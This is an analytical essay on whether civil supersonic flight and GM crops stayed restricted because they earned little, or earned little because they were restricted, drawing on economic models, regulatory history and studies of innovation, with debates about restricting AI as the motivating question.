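# Were Supersonic Flight and GM Crops Restricted Because They Earned Little, or Did They Earn Little Because They Were Restricted?

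## Do restrictions last only on technologies that earn little?

Civil supersonic flight and genetically modified (GM) crops both worked decades ago, but governments have kept them out of large markets ever since. Supersonic flight is flight faster than sound, and no airline has offered it since 2003. GM crops have new traits that scientists added by genetic engineering, mostly resistance to insects or tolerance of a weedkiller, and farmers in most countries are not allowed to grow them. A restriction here means a law, a regulator's rule or a missing approval that keeps a technology out of some use or market.

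Some writers think restrictions last only on technologies that earn little, because nobody has much reason to fight those restrictions. They expect a technology as lucrative as artificial intelligence (AI) to escape any lasting limit. Supersonic airliners and GM crops fit this view if they earned little because they had little to offer, but they are closer to counterexamples if they earned little because governments restricted them.

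### The two histories in outline

An aircraft flying faster than sound creates shock waves, which people on the ground hear as a sonic boom, a noise like a sharp crack or a clap of thunder. Britain and France built Concorde, which began carrying passengers in 1976 and is the only supersonic airliner to have seen long service. The US government paid Boeing to develop a larger and faster rival, but Congress ended the funding in 1971, before Boeing had finished a prototype.

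Two years after that vote the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, issued what this report calls the overland ban. The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) traces the ban to test flights in the 1960s and 1970s that angered the people underneath. The FAA said in 1973 that it did not object to speed itself. But it could not monitor or control sonic booms well enough to permit some and forbid others, and researchers had not found an acceptable level of boom. So the agency forbade civil aircraft to exceed Mach 1, the speed of sound, in the United States without special authorization. In 1978 it added that supersonic aircraft flying to or from US airports must not cause booms that reach the country from outside, which protected the coasts. Concorde kept crossing the Atlantic until British Airways and Air France retired it in 2003.

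The overland ban may end soon. An executive order in June 2025 told the FAA to repeal it, and the agency announced a proposal to do so on June 30, 2026 (Maharishi, 2026, *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land*). The proposal would let aircraft fly faster than sound over land as long as the boom's pressure at the surface stayed within 0.11 pounds per square foot. At the right height and speed, and in the right weather, shock waves bend away before they reach the ground. The American company Boom Supersonic demonstrated this in February 2025 with its XB-1 test aircraft, which BNN Bloomberg's *Supersonic flight is making a comeback decades after the Concorde* (2026) describes as the first independently developed jet to break the sound barrier. The House of Representatives had also passed a bill against the ban by early June 2026, according to Tech Times' *NASA X-59 Supersonic Flight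 Imminent as Congress Moves to Lift 53-Year Ban* (2026). The ban stands until the FAA issues a final rule, and new airliners will also need noise standards for takeoff and landing, which the agency has left to a later rule.

Farmers first planted GM crops on a large scale in 1996. *National and global impacts of genetically modified crops* (Hansen and Wingender, 2022) describes quick adoption in the United States, Canada, Argentina, Mexico, China and Australia. Governments in the European Union, Russia and much of Africa imposed cultivation bans, meaning laws, or a lasting absence of approval, that stop farmers from growing a GM crop. Many of them still gave import approval, which allows GM crops grown in other countries to be brought in as food or feed. According to a count from 2020, 29 countries allowed commercial cultivation and another 42 allowed only imports. Few countries have changed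 their policy after settling on one.

### The claim that profit wears restrictions down

Demand pull is the pressure that buyers, producers and investors put on a restriction because they gain from the technology it limits. According to the demand-pull argument, a technology that earns a lot creates companies with the money and motive to fight a restriction, workers whose jobs depend on the technology, and customers who would miss the product. Governments also gain a stake, because they collect taxes from the technology and fear that a rival country will get ahead. Even without coordinating, these groups oppose the restriction year after year, and its defenders, most of whom have other priorities, make concessions.

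US law used to confine banks to particular geographic areas, and *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Barry and Pollman, 2016) describes how profitable banks gradually weakened those limits by repeatedly pushing against them. Some newer companies hope to grow "too big to ban" before regulators can respond. When Virginia's motor vehicle department ordered the ride-hailing company Uber to stop operating, Uber sent its customers in the state the contact details of the official involved, and hundreds of them wrote in within a few days. Uber also hired lobbyists. Within 48 hours, the state's transportation secretary had told the department to leave Uber's drivers alone. In New York, Uber's supporters sent city hall more than 20,000 emails in five days against a proposed cap on the company's growth, and the mayor dropped the plan. Such victories can be temporary, however, and New York froze new licenses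 for ride-hailing cars in 2018.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, extend the argument from companies to whole societies. The three work at Mechanize, which aims to automate all jobs, so they have a stake in the conclusion. They argue that efforts to prevent a technology will fail when it offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages" to whoever adopts it. One of their examples is strong encryption, which the US government tried to control in the 1990s by classifying it as a munition and promoting back doors for the authorities. Those efforts collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet.

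They also try to explain why some restrictions did last. They argue that nuclear power was easy to hold back because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectric dams do much the same job for nearly the same price. Human cloning, they say, would take many decades to give any country an edge, so we can learn little from a single generation of restraint. They concede that societies can delay or regulate even a very valuable technology, but deny that societies can forgo it altogether.

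With those qualifications, the claim is that the more a technology would earn beyond what the next best substitute earns, and the sooner it would do so, the shorter a restriction on it will last. This is much more defensible than the slogan that money always wins. A few lucrative technologies under restriction today would not refute it, since it concerns how long restrictions last and allows for delay.

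Some of the evidence in Barry and Pollman's article fits poorly with the claim that restrictions last only on technologies that earn little, though. Many US states forbid car makers to sell directly to the public, a rule that protects independent dealers. When the article appeared, those laws had stood for over fifty years despite repeated attempts by the major manufacturers, which had plenty of money, to pare them back. Dealers earn their living from the restriction and have fought just as hard to keep it. So whether a restriction lasts should depend on the balance of pressure for and against it, and the technology's earnings indicate only the pressure against it. A defender of the claim may well be right to reply that the manufacturers had a tolerable substitute in selling through dealers. But an exception for substitutes can explain away almost any counterexample unless the defender specifies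 beforehand how good a substitute has to be.

Timing also matters, because a company banned from the start has no customers to mobilize. Uber grew in a legal gray area, so it already had customers to write emails on its behalf when officials moved against it.

### Low earnings as an effect of the restriction

The main objection is that there may be reverse causation. If the technologies under surviving restrictions earn very little, that could be because restrictions last only on technologies of little worth. But it could also be because the restrictions worked, since a technology that nobody may sell earns nothing. In that case, the restrictions caused the low earnings that were supposed to explain why they lasted.

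Matthijs Maas raises a similar concern in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay on technologies that states and firms chose not to build. He argues that people looking back at such a choice tend to conclude that the technology was never viable, and that anyone would have raced to build it if it had a chance of success. Maas grants that in a number of his cases the people who stopped a project did think it was unworkable, too expensive or redundant. In others, the cause was bureaucratic infighting, treaty commitments or public pressure. For example, nobody in England pursued mechanized sawmills for centuries because people widely and wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Such sawmills earned nothing in England during that time, but it would have been a mistake to infer that they could not have been useful.

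In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the Mechanize essay, Drago goes further and calls the essay's position unfalsifiable. If a technology counts as lacking a decisive advantage whenever a society holds it back, no case could disprove the claim. This seems a fair description of how people often make the argument, but it is somewhat too harsh on the essay. An analyst can check whether coal and gas can replace nuclear power, or how soon cloning would pay, without knowing which countries restricted either technology. However, the essay gives no threshold for "overwhelming" and no estimate of what the restricted technologies would have been worth.

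Critics of the claim also have to guess what restricted technologies would have earned. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, lists technologies that she thinks have substantial economic value and that people have drastically slowed out of concern for safety or ethics. The list includes GM foods, nuclear energy, fracking and vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills some 500,000 people a year. (US regulators barred human trials of those vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s.) She concludes that economic forces are "feebler than commonly thought". But she presents the economic value of these technologies as a guess, and a defender of demand pull can guess lower. Either side can therefore cite GM crops as evidence, depending on what it assumes they would have earned.

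### What a technology earns and what it would have earned

A technology's observed value is what it earns with the restriction in place, and its unrestricted value is what it would earn without the restriction. Accountants can in principle add up the observed value, but the unrestricted value has to be estimated. The claim about demand pull is interesting only if it concerns unrestricted value, because it is close to a truism that restricted technologies have low observed value.

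Hansen and Wingender's work on GM crops shows how far a technology's observed gains can fall below what it would bring without restrictions. They compared crops that have GM varieties with crops that don't, before and after each country approved GM crops, and used countries that never approved them as a further comparison. From the resulting yield gains, they calculated that GM crops raised the value of world farm output by about $39 billion in 2019. They estimate that output would have been worth another $69 billion without any cultivation bans. On those figures, the observed gain was roughly a third of the unrestricted one. The $69 billion estimate is less certain because it applies the yield gains to countries that have never had them. It also depends on crop prices, which a much larger harvest would probably push down.

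Those billions are the value of crops at the farm, not anyone's profit. Farmers have to pay for the seed, and seed companies collect only part of what the seed is worth to farmers. Demand pull depends heavily on who gets the money. Hansen and Wingender estimate that poorer countries, notably African ones, would gain the most from an end to the bans. Much of that gain would go to many small farmers, who would each gain a little and don't have much influence over a ministry. A smaller sum going to one company might well produce more lobbying. Barry and Pollman make the general point that when a law's costs are spread thinly over the public, the people who bear them have little incentive to resist.

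### Earnings, social value and the buyer who says no

A technology's earnings also differ from its social value, which is the benefit to everyone it affects minus the harm. Scientists engineered golden rice to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A, for children in poor countries whose diets lack the vitamin. Its developers arranged for poor farmers to have the seed without paying a license fee. If the rice works as they hope, its social value is large, but they earn nothing from it. No company would lose revenue if a government kept it out, so a restriction on golden rice could last for decades without being evidence about whether restrictions on *profitable* technologies last. Earnings can also exceed social value. A supersonic airliner's ticket sales don't account for the annoyance of everyone who hears the boom, so a ban might be justified even if the airline would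 have made a large profit.

Attempts to measure what restraint has cost tend not to separate the benefit to the public from the revenue a firm could earn. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, from a group that studies the future of AI, collects cases in which someone could have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but held back out of concern for harm to others. Its companion list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, puts the value forgone on geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, at between one and ten trillion dollars a year by mid-century. The actors it names are large countries and global organizations. The public would receive that benefit mostly as avoided damage, and no firm could charge for more than a small part of it. The estimate is therefore a poor guide to how hard anyone will lobby for geoengineering, even though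 restraint may cost the world that much.

A private buyer's refusal also differs from a legal restriction, because it lowers a technology's unrestricted value, whereas a ban lowers only its observed value. In the 1990s the American company Monsanto sold a GM potato that resisted beetles, with the full approval of US regulators. McDonald's and several large potato processors decided against using it, and Monsanto stopped selling it in 2001. There was no ban for demand pull to weaken. The low earnings came from the buyers, and repealing every GM law in the United States would not have changed their minds. The distinction is harder to apply when a buyer refuses because of a law somewhere else, as a food company might if it sells to a country that keeps GM crops out. In that case the foreign restriction indirectly causes some of the low earnings.

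### Two kinds of stalling

Supersonic flight has stalled far more completely than GM crops, though people who cite them together often describe both as stalled. Supersonic passenger service has ended, and its observed value has been zero since 2003, over the oceans as well as over land, although the US ban never stopped airlines from flying supersonically over the mid-Atlantic. GM crops covered about 190 million hectares in 2019, roughly an eighth of the world's cropland, but they have stalled in breadth. Cotton, maize, soybean and rapeseed make up more than 98 percent of GM production, and in Hansen and Wingender's data, which end in 2019, no country grew GM wheat or rice commercially. Most countries don't grow any GM crops.

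So GM crops do not earn little worldwide. They support the demand-pull claim only if they would earn little in the countries that ban them, or if the missing species would earn little anywhere. Sales figures can't test either condition. In a country with an effective cultivation ban, legal earnings from growing GM crops are zero whatever the crops are worth, just as legal earnings from supersonic passenger flights across the United States have been zero since 1973. Evidence of what such markets would have paid has to come from places the restrictions didn't reach, such as the North Atlantic and the farms of Iowa and Argentina, and from what people did when a restriction was evaded or lifted.

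## How restriction and low value can cause each other

Reverse causation is one alternative to the demand-pull explanation of why restricted technologies tend to earn little. Others are that a third factor causes both the restriction and the low earnings, or that each sustains the other.

### Four explanations for one pattern

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach held in a posthumous 1956 book that when two kinds of event occur together more often than they would by chance, either one causes the other or a third factor causes both (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle*, 2020).

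Low value may let a restriction last, because nobody has enough at stake to fight it. If this were the only effect, repeal would make little difference, because the technology would still earn little.

Under reverse causation, the restriction lowers the value, so repeal would raise earnings, perhaps by a lot.

A common cause is a third factor that produces both the restriction and the low value. Suppose many people in a country distrust GM food, so they don't buy it and they vote for politicians who promise to ban it. For supersonic flight, the common cause may be physical, because the shock waves that people hear as a boom also create drag, which makes the aircraft burn more fuel. If a common cause fully explained both the restriction and the low value, repeal would not raise earnings, and higher earnings would not lead to repeal.

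Low value and restriction may also reinforce each other. A restriction lowers a technology's earnings, low earnings leave the technology with few defenders, and the restriction stays in place and keeps earnings low. The claim that low value protects restrictions and the claim that restrictions destroy value would then both describe part of the same process.

A barometer is the standard illustration of a common cause. Its mercury often drops before a storm because falling air pressure causes both, but the barometer doesn't affect the weather. If the pressure falls, a storm is just as likely when the barometer is broken. Similarly, if public distrust caused both the bans on GM crops and their low value, the crops should be worth as much in countries with a ban as in equally distrustful countries without one.

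Reichenbach's own example also shows that a general pattern may not explain a single case. In a small theater troupe, the leading man and the leading lady each fall ill on 17 percent of nights. Both are ill on 7.3 percent of nights, although coincidence alone would produce 2.9 percent, because they eat at the same restaurants, which sometimes serve tainted food. But on 12 percent of the nights when both are ill, the food was fine. So even if low earnings explained why most restrictions last, they might not explain the overland ban.

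Economists call this kind of loop simultaneity. Chalak and Hall's *Endogeneity and Simultaneity* defines it as the case in which a model determines several variables at the same time, often because they depend on one another. For example, the price of a crop depends on how much farmers bring to market, which in turn depends on the price. *Simultaneity bias/reverse causation*, a set of university course notes, uses the example of police and crime. Cities hire more police when crime is high, and criminals commit fewer crimes when there are more police. Someone comparing cities might find the most police where there was the most crime and wrongly conclude that police do not reduce crime. The textbook *Introductory Econometrics* calls this error simultaneity bias, which arises when an analyst estimates one of two interlocking relationships and ignores the other.

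The other term is endogenous policy, meaning a policy that is partly a product of the conditions it affects. A standard source, *Unnatural Experiments?* (2000) by the economists Besley and Case, considers what follows if US states make policy as "purposeful action" in response to their own economic and political conditions. An analyst who compares states as if they had adopted their policies at random may measure the effects of those conditions instead of the effects of the policy. The economist Dani Rodrik goes further in *Why We Learn Nothing from Regressing Economic Growth on Policies* (2012), arguing that when governments systematically adjust policy to economic or political aims, the usual statistical comparison of countries gives no information about whether the policy works.

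Ignoring one direction of causation can produce a very large error. Economists used to be puzzled that trade barriers seemed to reduce imports so little. Trefler (1993), in *Trade Liberalization and the Theory of Endogenous Protection*, started from the theory that governments give more protection to industries that face more imports. In the raw data, this partly cancels out the reduction in imports that barriers cause. When Trefler allowed for both effects, the estimated effect of US barriers on imports was ten times as large.

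Restrictions lower earnings, and low earnings help restrictions last. Both effects strengthen the observed link between restrictions and low earnings, so anyone who attributes the entire link to one of them, whether demand pull or the harm that restrictions do, will overestimate that effect.

### A model with three technologies

A small model shows how the loop can produce misleading evidence for demand pull. Its numbers are invented for illustration. A technology's yearly earnings are

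*sV* − *F*

where *V* is what its yearly sales would be with all markets open, *s* is the share of those sales that the restriction leaves open, and *F* is a fixed cost that the maker pays however much it sells. The restriction lasts if earnings under it stay below a political threshold, *T*. Suppose that *s* is 0.3, *F* is 1 and *T* is 4, with all the money in billions of dollars. The table shows what happens to three technologies under the same restriction.

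| Technology | Sales with all markets open (*V*) | Earnings under the restriction | Earnings without it | Does the restriction last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 9 | Yes |
| B | 4 | 0.2 | 3 | Yes |
| C | 20 | 5 | 19 | No |

Technologies A and B are still restricted and earn an average of 1.1 billion dollars, while C, whose restrictions ended, now earns 19 billion. A and B would earn an average of 6 billion in open markets, so restriction accounts for more than a quarter of the gap between them and C. Someone who knew only the observed values would therefore overestimate the evidence that only poor earners stay restricted.

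The demand-pull argument is correct for B but not for A. B would earn less than the threshold even if every market were open. A would earn 9 billion in open markets, more than twice the threshold, and the restriction on A lasts only because it has already cut A's earnings to 2 billion.

A's result holds for a range of potential sales. With these values of *s*, *F* and *T*, a technology escapes only if its potential sales are at least (*T* + *F*)/*s*, or 16.7 billion dollars. In open markets, potential sales of 5 billion would be enough to reach the threshold. Every technology between these two figures is trapped like A, and stricter restrictions widen the range. If the restriction left only a tenth of the market open, the range would stretch from 5 to 50 billion.

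Earnings still matter in this model, since C escapes and a larger *V* always helps. But the earnings that count politically are those a technology makes in the markets still open to it, or made before the restriction, not its potential sales in closed markets.

### Breadth, timing and expectations

Whether A stays restricted can depend on how broad the restriction is, while B stays restricted at any breadth. If the restriction left half the market open instead of 30 percent, A would earn 4 billion dollars and reach the threshold. If it left only a fifth open, even C, the most valuable of the three, would earn just 3 billion and stay restricted.

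Timing can matter just as much. Suppose A has been on sale everywhere for some years when officials first propose to restrict it. They face an industry that earns 9 billion dollars a year, and the proposal fails. If the restriction comes before those sales, officials face an industry that earns 2 billion dollars a year, and the restriction lasts. The technology and the politics are the same in both cases. Uber's history in Virginia was closer to the first case.

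Coate and Morris (1995), in *Policy Persistence*, explain more formally how a policy can change the politics around it. They argue that past adoption affects whether a policy continues because people invest in response to the policy and can't fully recover the investment if it ends. The common explanation, that policies last because interest groups defend them, can't account for this effect, since a group strong enough to defend a policy should have been strong enough to get it adopted in the first place.

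In their model, a firm chooses between two lines of business, and a government policy favors one of them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the firm earns 10 million dollars in its present business and would earn 13 million in the favored one, but switching costs 2 million. Before the firm switches, the policy is worth 1 million to it, which is the extra 3 million minus the switching cost. After the firm has switched, losing the policy would mean paying another 2 million to go back and then earning 10 million, so keeping the policy is worth 5 million. The difference between the two values is always twice the switching cost. Some politicians who wouldn't be swayed by lobbying worth 1 million will be swayed by lobbying worth 5 million, and under them the policy survives because the government once adopted it.

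Coate and Morris have subsidies and tariffs in mind, but a restriction on one technology also benefits whoever sells the substitute. Under a cultivation ban, food companies may build supply chains that keep GM ingredients out, and repealing the ban would then hurt them. In the three-technology model, *T* rises over the years while A's earnings stay low. Political scientists call such effects policy feedback, a term that EconoFact traces to work by Paul Pierson, Theda Skocpol and others in the 1990s.

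The result depends on two conditions. First, switching must be costly. If it costs nothing, past policy has no effect on future policy, so restrictions should be hardest to remove where the makers of substitutes have sunk the most money. Second, Coate and Morris assume that the firm lobbies and that ordinary citizens, who each lose only a little, do not. If the losers could organize as well as the firm, a policy that cost them more than it earned the firm would not survive in their model. This matters for cultivation bans because the gains from ending them would go largely to small farmers.

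A serious objection to the loop is that investors look ahead. The backers of A would gain 7 billion dollars a year from repeal, and could in principle borrow against that prospect to pay for lobbying. If a dollar of forgone earnings carried even 29 percent of the political weight of a dollar actually earned, the pressure would be 2 + 0.29 × 7, or just over 4 billion, which is enough to end the restriction on A. B would stay restricted, since it has only 3 billion to gain in total. So the loop keeps A restricted only if politicians and investors heavily discount earnings that don't exist yet.

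Restriction and low value may well cause each other in many cases. A company that was never founded has no employees or customers to write to legislators, and the people who would have founded it may not know that they would have. Coate and Morris summarize a model by Fernandez and Rodrik (1991) in which a majority of voters would support a reform once it was in place but reject it beforehand, because each voter is unsure whether they would benefit. These arguments are weak when a few rich companies are confident they would benefit and can already afford to lobby.

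### How a closed market shrinks a technology over time

So far *V* has been constant, but a long restriction is likely to reduce it too, because fixed costs take up a larger share of revenue in a smaller market. In the model, a fixed cost of 1 billion dollars takes up 10 percent of A's revenue when all markets are open and 33 percent when only 30 percent of sales remain. If the maker raises prices to cover this, it loses some of the customers it could still serve. The problem is especially bad for aircraft, because a maker has to recover enormous development costs from few planes.

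Smaller earnings also pay for fewer improvements. Suppose a new generation of technology A costs 18 billion dollars to develop, and all the money has to come from its earnings. The maker could afford a new generation every two years in open markets, but only every nine under the restriction. Even if earnings never grew, after 18 years it would have developed nine new generations in open markets and two under the restriction. Outside investors could fill part of the gap, but they have less reason to when most of the market is closed.

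This effect is hard to measure because cause again runs both ways. Large markets attract innovation, but better products also create larger markets. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, addressed this problem by using the aging of the US population. Younger people use more antibiotics, for instance, while the middle-aged use more antivirals. So when the large generation born after the Second World War reached middle age, the potential market grew for some drugs and shrank for others, for reasons unrelated to scientific progress. Acemoglu and Linn divided drugs into 33 categories and worked out how much each age group spent on each category. They kept those spending patterns fixed, so that only the number and income of people in each age group could change the estimated market. Then they compared these changes with US drug approvals from 1970 to 2000.

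A 1 percent increase in a category's potential market, which reflects demographic change alone, led to about 4 percent more new non-generic drugs (drugs that were not copies of existing ones). The same increase went with growth of about 4 percent in the actual market, so innovation grew roughly in proportion to actual sales. Drugs with entirely new active ingredients increased at least as much, so the response wasn't limited to minor variations on old drugs.

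Acemoglu and Linn also describe a study by Amy Finkelstein of government decisions that made certain vaccines more profitable. In 1991, for example, US authorities recommended that all infants receive the hepatitis B vaccine, and in 1993 Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, began to pay for flu shots. Companies responded by running more clinical trials of new vaccines against those diseases. This evidence is closer to the effect of a restriction because government policy directly changed the size of the market.

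Later estimates for drugs are lower. Dubois, De Mouzon and colleagues found in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation* that a 10 percent larger market brings only about 2.5 percent more new chemical entities, their measure of innovation. If innovation is proportional to market size, a restriction that closes 70 percent of a market would eliminate about 70 percent of new products. On the estimate by Dubois and colleagues, it would eliminate about a quarter. Both figures extrapolate far beyond the changes in market size that the researchers studied, and aircraft or seeds may respond differently from drugs. But even the lower figure would add up to a considerable loss over several decades.

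Research on regulation supports the same conclusion. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, studied French labor rules that apply to firms with 50 or more employees. These firms must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other things, so growing from 49 employees to 50 is expensive. They compared French firms of different sizes, using data on 182,347 firms from 1994 to 2007. Comparing whole countries would have been risky because, as Aghion and colleagues note, innovative countries may be less likely to adopt such rules. Larger firms were generally more likely to hold patents, but the share of firms with patents dropped suddenly just below 50 employees.

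Firms near the threshold might differ from others in ways unrelated to the rules. For a stronger test, Aghion and colleagues looked at how firms responded when foreign demand for their products rose. For example, a French firm that already exported cars to China benefited when Chinese consumers began buying more cars, a change the firm did little to cause. On average, a 10 percent larger market led to about 1.1 percent more patents. Firms with 45 to 49 employees responded far less, as one would expect if they were avoiding growth.

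Using a model of the whole economy, Aghion and colleagues estimate that the rules act like a tax of about 2.6 percent on profits and reduce total innovation by about 5.7 percent, which is substantial for rules that do not prohibit any product. The rules reduced incremental patents, meaning those for modest improvements, but not radical innovation. Aghion and colleagues suggest that a firm willing to cross the threshold will aim for something big enough to be worth it. The loss of incremental innovation could hold back a technology that already exists in a crude form, because such a technology often needs modest improvements to become cheap.

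Basic science may be less vulnerable. In *Market Size and Research*, Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins (2021) examined biomedical research after the US introduced Medicare Part D, which covers prescription drugs for older people and so enlarged the market for some drugs more than for others. They found no effect of market size on research in the following decade. If the same holds when a market shrinks, scientists may keep learning about a restricted technology while companies stop turning that knowledge into products.

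As a result, a technology's unrestricted value can mean what it would earn if governments lifted the restriction today, with whatever products and companies are left. It can also mean what it would earn if the restriction had never existed and companies had spent decades investing in it and improving it. The second amount is likely to be larger, possibly much larger. Disappointing sales soon after repeal would be good evidence that the first amount is low, but rather weak evidence that the second is.

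### Observations that separate the explanations

When two things cause each other, economists try to separate the effects by looking for something that directly changes only one of them. Chalak and Hall credit the idea to Philip Wright, who was studying the markets for animal and vegetable oils in 1928. Weather affects how much farmers can supply but not how much customers want at a given price. When bad weather pushes the price up, the fall in purchases shows how customers respond to price. *Unnatural Experiments?* applies the same approach to the benefits that US states pay injured workers, using political variables to isolate changes in policy.

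Testing whether a restriction lowers a technology's value would similarly require an event that changed the restriction for reasons unrelated to that value, such as a court ruling on procedure. Testing demand pull would require an event that changed the technology's value for reasons unrelated to the restriction. An outbreak of an insect pest, for instance, would make an insect-resistant crop more valuable without directly changing anyone's opinion of genetic engineering. If governments then relaxed their bans, demand pull would be the likely reason. Two histories can't support a statistical analysis, but five kinds of observation can partly substitute for one.

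The order of events is the easiest thing to check. If a technology earned little while its markets were open, a later restriction did not cause those low earnings unless companies expected it. Acemoglu and Linn conclude that drug research responds to expected changes in market size 10 to 20 years ahead, and a company that expects a ban has the same reason to adjust early. Congress stopped funding Boeing's supersonic airliner two years before the overland ban, but that doesn't rule out sonic booms as a factor in the decision. The order of events also can't rule out a common cause, which could lower earnings first and lead to a restriction later.

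Places without the restriction show what buyers paid when they had a choice. Aghion and colleagues made this kind of comparison. In France, where labor rules jump at 50 employees, patenting leveled off among larger firms, but they did not see this in Britain or the United States, which have no comparable jump. Such comparisons can mislead because governments usually have reasons for their policies. If the countries that gained most from GM crops were the first to allow them, their gains will overstate what other countries are missing. Comparisons can also understate the loss, because a restriction can lower value in places where it doesn't apply. Farmers may avoid a legal crop that their export customers refuse, and a manufacturer shut out of one large market has higher unit costs in all the others.

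Comparing restricted products and uses with exempt ones in the same country holds national wealth and the general public mood constant. Supersonic flights over the ocean were exempt from the overland ban, and GM cotton has faced fewer import barriers than GM maize. Sales of the exempt product can also help to estimate what the whole market would be worth, but only if the analyst scales up sales rather than earnings. In the model, A sells 3 billion dollars' worth in the 30 percent of the market that remains open. Scaling up those sales gives 10 billion, and subtracting the fixed cost of 1 billion gives the correct answer of 9 billion. Scaling up A's earnings of 2 billion would give only 6.7 billion, because that would count the fixed cost more than three times. The method fails if the exempt part of the market is unusual. Officials may have exempted a product because it was especially lucrative,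 or because nobody cared enough about it to object.

Illegal use is strong evidence that a technology is worth something to its users, who risk punishment as well as paying the price. It counts heavily against the idea that a restriction lasts because nobody wants the product. It is much weaker evidence of what the technology's makers would earn, because a farmer who plants smuggled seed may pay nothing to the company that developed it, and a smuggler has no development costs to recover. The absence of illegal use is evidence of low demand only when people could break the law without being caught, as a farmer can by hiding the origin of a bag of seed but an airline could not by flying a supersonic service across the United States.

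Repealing a restriction comes closest to an experiment. If earnings rise quickly afterward, the restriction was probably holding them down. If they don't, low value or a common cause becomes a more likely explanation, though the restriction may also have done damage that takes years to undo. But governments often repeal a restriction when something else has changed, such as the quality of the technology or the mood of the public, and that change could be the reason earnings rise. *Can Policy Changes Be Treated as Natural Experiments?* examines this risk for US state taxes on cigarettes and beer. It estimates how buyers respond using only the tax changes linked to the timing of state elections, and its results differ considerably from those of the standard method.

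A repeal forced from outside is more informative, especially if the government is free to bring the restriction back. Coate and Morris make a related argument that when an international lender demands a policy reform in return for a loan, the reform may outlast the loan, because firms invest while it is in force and then defend it. The same effect would distinguish technologies A and B in the model. Suppose a court suspends both restrictions for several years. A's earnings rise to 9 billion dollars, well above the threshold, and the government can't restore the restriction on it. B's earnings rise to only 3 billion, and the government restores the restriction.

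## Weak demand for supersonic flight where no ban applied

Two supersonic airliners flew where the US overland ban did not apply, Concorde over the oceans and the Soviet Tupolev Tu-144 over land. Neither came close to repaying its development cost. Some people conclude that supersonic airliners would have failed even without the ban. They argue that these aircraft cost far more to run than ordinary jets, that too few passengers would pay the difference, that airlines turned Concorde down before the ban existed, and that supersonic airliners lost money even where they were allowed to fly. Some of these premises have much better evidence than others.

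### What a supersonic seat cost

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a research agency of the US Congress, compared supersonic and ordinary airliners in *Impact of Advanced Air Transport Technology* (1980). Its chapter *Variables Affecting a Supersonic Transport Market* estimates that the American supersonic airliner, as designed by 1970, would have cost 3.6 to 4.0 times as much to build as an equivalent subsonic one. Speed makes up for part of this, because a supersonic airliner can carry about twice as many passengers in a day, even allowing for time on the ground. At 3.8 times the price, each seat-mile (one seat flown one mile) would have to cover about 1.9 times as much of the aircraft's cost. Crews and maintenance workers also produce more seat-miles per hour. OTA therefore put total operating costs at 1.35 to 1.45 times those of a subsonic jet, and fares would have had to rise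 in proportion.

Speed doesn't save fuel, though. OTA thought a later design, ready around 1990, might cost only 2.5 times as much to build and 1.2 to 1.3 times as much to operate. But it would still burn roughly 1.5 to 2 times as much fuel per seat-mile as the subsonic jets of 1980, which would leave it badly exposed to the price of oil. In one comparison, doubling the price of fuel from its 1976 level raised operating costs by 33 percent for the supersonic aircraft and 19 percent for the subsonic one. A supersonic airliner that had cost 25 percent more to run than a subsonic one would then cost about 40 percent more.

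These estimates are for aircraft that nobody built, and they depend on the maker's expected sales, which a ban would reduce. But no plausible number of sales would have removed the fuel penalty, so the premise about costs seems sound.

The premise about passengers is weaker, because higher costs alone don't show that the market was tiny. OTA used an analysis of travelers' choices between jets and propeller aircraft around 1960, and between Concorde and subsonic jets in the 1970s. Business travelers appeared willing to pay about 2.6 times their hourly income to save an hour, and other travelers 1.3 times. At the incomes forecast for 1995, about 35 percent of passengers between New York and Paris would have chosen a supersonic flight costing 75 percent more, and about 80 percent would have chosen one costing 25 percent more. If these estimates are roughly right, fares 35 to 45 percent higher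 would have left plenty of customers on long routes. However, OTA warned that such estimates are imprecise, and people in the 1970s had less to spend.

The people asked to risk money on the American airliner were less optimistic. *Advanced High-Speed Aircraft*, another chapter of the OTA report, describes two FAA-sponsored studies from 1962 and 1963 that found "no direct economic justification" for the program. The FAA then commissioned more forecasts, which rose from a range of 25 to 125 aircraft to more than 800. President Kennedy had wanted manufacturers to pay at least a quarter of the cost, but *Make America Boom Again* (Dourado and Hammond, 2016) reports that none of the bidders offered more than 10 percent. Dourado and Hammond want the overland ban repealed, so they have no obvious motive to understate the aircraft's value.

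### Cancellations before the ban

Airlines reserved places in the Concorde production line by taking out options, which did not oblige them to buy. In a written answer to the British Parliament, a minister counted 74 options from 16 airlines, including 38 held by US airlines (Hansard, 1976). Only nine of the 74 led to firm orders, all from the state-owned airlines of Britain and France, the countries that built the aircraft.

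In the table below, the dates of the ban come from the Federal Register, where the US government publishes its rules, and most of the airline dates come from Heritage Concorde's *Concorde orders and options*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 1970 | The FAA proposes the overland ban |
| March 1971 | Congress ends funding for Boeing's supersonic airliner |
| June and November 1972 | Air Canada and United Airlines drop their Concorde options |
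| January 31, 1973 | Pan Am drops its options, and the management of Trans World Airlines (TWA) recommends doing the same |
| February and March 1973 | More US airlines withdraw, including American and Continental |
| March 28, 1973 | The FAA publishes the final rule |
| April 27, 1973 | The ban takes effect |
| October 1973 | Arab oil producers begin an embargo, and oil prices soar |

Most of the Concorde cancellations came before the oil crisis, although Dourado and Hammond write that airlines abandoned the plane in large numbers after it. On Heritage Concorde's dates, every US airline had withdrawn before the ban took effect and more than six months before the embargo. Some of those dates may be slightly too early. The Press' *No Concorde purchase* (1973), a New Zealand newspaper report from March 31, describes Continental as the fourth US airline to cancel in two months, while Heritage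 Concorde's list would make it the sixth. But Hansard (1973) shows that Pan Am and TWA, the two most important customers, had decided by February 1, when the House of Commons discussed their decisions.

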